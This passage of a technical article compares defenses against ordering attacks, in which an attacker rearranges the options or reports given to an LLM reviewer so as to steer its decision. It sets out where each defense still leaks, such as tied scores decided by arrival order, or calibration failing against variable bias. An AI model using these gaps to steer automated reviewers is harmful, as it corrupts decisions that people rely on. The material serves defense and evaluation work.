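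The first two remedies in the table are forms of calibration, which corrects the model's probabilities after it has answered. If a model gives the first position 40% on average and the other three 20% each, calibration halves the first position's probability relative to the others. This works if the model has the same bias on every question. If it is biased toward the first position on half the questions and toward the last on the other half, the two biases largely cancel in the average, so the correction does little even though the order still affects individual answers.

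Liu and colleagues think most of their model's order sensitivity was of this second kind. Dividing out the average preference also worsened the results on the smaller test sets. With 151 options, the method had to estimate the preference for every position from about ten questions, and the drop rose from 10.7 points to 16.9.

Calibration may also have looked less useful than it is because the correct answers in the training data were evenly spread over all positions. A model without that training may have a more constant bias, such as Gemini 3 Flash's preference for the second answer on JudgeBench. Even with such a model, calibration would weaken an attack but not stop it.

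Training on reshuffled options also weakens an attack but does not prevent it. After four rounds of training, the drop was 9.5 points, compared with 14.2 points for a model trained for four rounds with the options in a fixed order. Repeating the data seems to have caused overfitting that offset most of the benefit of shuffling.

Averaging over random orders reduced the drop from 10.4 points to 7.0 with two orders, 5.0 with four and 3.5 with eight. The drop was harder to remove when there were more options. On one test, averaging over eight orders left a drop of 0.1 points with four options and 2.8 with 60. Each test drew fresh orders, so the remaining drop shows how much the answer still depends on which orders are drawn.

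The shortlist method stops an ordering attack because nothing in it depends on the order in which the options arrive. The model first answers yes or no for each option alone, and the method keeps at least three of the most likely options. It then rotates this shortlist, starting from an order set by the yes-or-no scores, and averages the results. Long lists require many passes, with an average of 98 per question for 151 options.

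### Scoring items separately

Separate encoding turns the question and each option into vectors in separate passes and then compares them. This also stops an ordering attack, but it lowered accuracy by 7.4 points. The model processes each option without the question, so it tends to match options to the question by topic.

The problem is clearest in questions with a negation. When asked which of several things is not an electromagnetic wave, the model chose X-rays instead of sound. On 205 such questions it scored 44.4%, against 68.0% for the ordinary model. It also confused requests on the same subject, such as checking an alarm and setting one. But on a set of banking requests it scored 90.6%, slightly better than the ordinary model, so the loss depends on the task.

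A language model that reviews one report per call doesn't have this weakness, because each prompt can include the question and the grading criteria. *One Pass, Any Order* (2026) applies the same principle to product recommendations within a single pass. Each candidate's score depends only on that candidate and the shared context, so the other candidates and their order can't affect it. As with the swap rule, the software must not break tied scores by arrival time.

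A reviewer that scores each report separately cannot compare them. If a speed report relies on a setting described as unsafe in the security report, for example, the reviewer cannot detect the conflict. Summarizing the reports separately and then making a joint decision allows some comparison, and this method resisted steering in the ChronosAttack tests.

### Tree attention

Tree attention removes order from the calculation without separating the options from the question. It changes both sources of position bias in a transformer, the causal mask and the position encoding. Applied to the release reviewer, it would work as follows:

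1. The instructions and the question come first, at positions 1 to 100, for example.
2. Each of the four reports starts at position 101, as if it were the only one.
3. The mask lets each word in a report draw on the instructions and on earlier words in the same report, but not on the other reports.
4. A final token, placed after the end of the longest report, draws on everything and produces the decision.

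Each report's vectors are then the same wherever the report appears in the input. The final token takes a weighted sum of those vectors, and the order of the terms doesn't affect a sum, so swapping two reports doesn't change the result.

In the tests by Liu and colleagues, a model trained with tree attention had the same average accuracy as the ordinary model, 67.9%, and a drop of zero. Adding tree attention to the ordinary model without retraining also gave a drop of zero, but lowered average accuracy by 1.1 points. Training with tree attention took about 20% longer per step, and a typical answer to an MMLU-Pro question took 39 milliseconds instead of 36.

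The guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and the order of the options can affect the rounding. This can change the answer when two options are almost tied. At the usual precision, the answer changed in at most 0.06% of comparisons between orders, and it never changed at higher precision, so an attacker would gain almost nothing from this effect.

The main uncertainty is whether these results extend to reviewers. The controlled tests used one family of small models that pick from a list without writing any reasoning, and the options were mostly short. Information from separate reports can't be combined until the final token, which may matter more when the reports are long and contradict one another. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models via Shared Positions* (2026) makes the same two changes in models that also process images, so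 the method isn't limited to text.

### Set-Based Prompting, PINE and RoToR

Tree attention follows Set-Based Prompting, a design by McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024). In *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, they proved that giving items shared positions and masking attention between them makes a transformer's output independent of the items' order. They applied the method to existing models without retraining. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy was mostly within the range that ordinary reordering produced, but for Llama 3 it was as low as in the worst order.

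The proof doesn't cover position numbers written into the text. If the software labels the items "1", "2" and "3" as they arrive, the labels reveal the order the method is supposed to hide. McIlroy-Young and colleagues therefore left the options unnumbered, even though numbers improved accuracy. An operator can avoid the problem by using labels that stay with each item in any order, such as "Security".

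Set-Based Prompting did much worse on long lists. *RoToR* (Yoon, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) tested it on questions whose answer was in one of several documents. With Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy was 42.5% with ten documents and 14.1% with 30. The unmodified model scored 51.5% to 55.6% with 30, depending on where the answer was. The paper attributes the poor results to the missing connections between documents and to position numbers unlike those the model saw in training. Adding tree attention to a decision model caused a much smaller loss, possibly because the task was simpler.

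PINE, introduced in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), restores the connections between documents, so the model can draw on all the others when it processes each one. It treats the document it is processing as the last one and arranges the others by relevance, with the most relevant closest. It measures relevance by attention scores computed without position encoding. This arrangement doesn't depend on the input order, so in theory the output is the same for any order.

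The paper reports that PINE raised the accuracy of Llama 3 70B on RewardBench's reasoning pairs from 78.9% to 87.6%. The 78.9% baseline is for pairs in random order. Without PINE, the same model scored 87.8% when the better answer always came first and 80.3% when it always came second. Random order should give a result near the midpoint, about 84%, so the reported baseline looks too low. Measured from the midpoint, the gain is about 3.6 points for this model and close to zero for the 8B version. PINE took about twice as long as the ordinary model for pairs and eight times as long for 20 documents.

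PINE's guarantee can also fail in practice. Yoon and colleagues found that rounding gave many documents identical relevance scores, leaving an average of only 17.3 different scores among 30 documents. The input order could then decide how tied documents were ranked. PINE as they tested it therefore weakens an ordering attack, but stopping one would require a tie-break that ignores input order.

RoToR replaces the relevance scores with one fixed global order, such as an alphabetical sort of the documents' text. In effect, this is deterministic sorting inside the model. Suppose the global order is A, B, C, D. While the model processes B, it arranges the documents as C, D, A, B, so that B comes last and can attend to all the others. While it processes A, it arranges them as B, C, D, A. For the question and answer that follow, the order is always A, B, C, D. If the software only sorted the prompt,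 A would come first and could not attend to the other three.

With 30 documents and Llama 3.1 8B, RoToR scored about 59%, compared with about 54% for PINE, and took 43% less time. On Qwen1.5-4B, it scored 45%, below the unmodified model's average. Reversing the alphabetical order lowered Llama's accuracy by about 1.5 points, which suggests that the choice of global order still matters a little. RoToR stops an attacker who can only delay documents, but its sort key needs the same care as in ordinary sorting.

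Some lists contain an item that refers to the others, such as the option "none of the above". For these lists, Yoon and colleagues run both the ordinary model and RoToR and use the more confident answer, with a bonus for the ordinary model. This restored accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, but lost most of RoToR's stability. When the options were reversed, the ordinary model lost 3.5 points, RoToR alone lost 0.6 and the combination lost 3.4. An operator who needs protection from an attacker should instead keep the special option out of the reordered set and always put it in the same place.

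### What each method requires

Set-Based Prompting, PINE and RoToR need no training, but an operator has to change the code that runs the model. Set-Based Prompting needed a separate implementation for each model family. Customers of hosted models such as Claude or GPT can't change the attention mask or position numbers, so only the provider could offer them these methods. Those customers can still run the prompt with the items in several orders or score each item in a separate call.

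| Method | What the operator needs | Effect on an attacker who controls only the order |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore order | Control of the prompt | Weakens the attack at best |
| Both orders of a pair, with a neutral tie rule | Two calls | Stops it |
| Several orders built from a sorted list | One call per order | Stops it |
| Several orders built from arrival order | One call per order | Weakens it |
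| Fresh random orders | One call per order | Stops steering in a single attempt, but retries get new draws |
| Calibration | Output probabilities and sample questions | Weakens it at best |
| Training on reshuffled items | The ability to train the model | Weakens it |
| Separate scoring, with a neutral tie rule | One call per item | Stops it |
| Tree attention or Set-Based Prompting | The model's weights and code | Stops it, apart from rare rounding effects |
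| PINE | The model's weights and code | Stops it in theory, but tied scores can let order back in |
| RoToR | The model's weights and code, and a safe sort key | Stops it, apart from small rounding effects |

The attention methods also need all the items in one block, with the instructions before it and any remaining text after it. An agent's operator would therefore have to hold tool results until all of them arrive, as with ordinary sorting.
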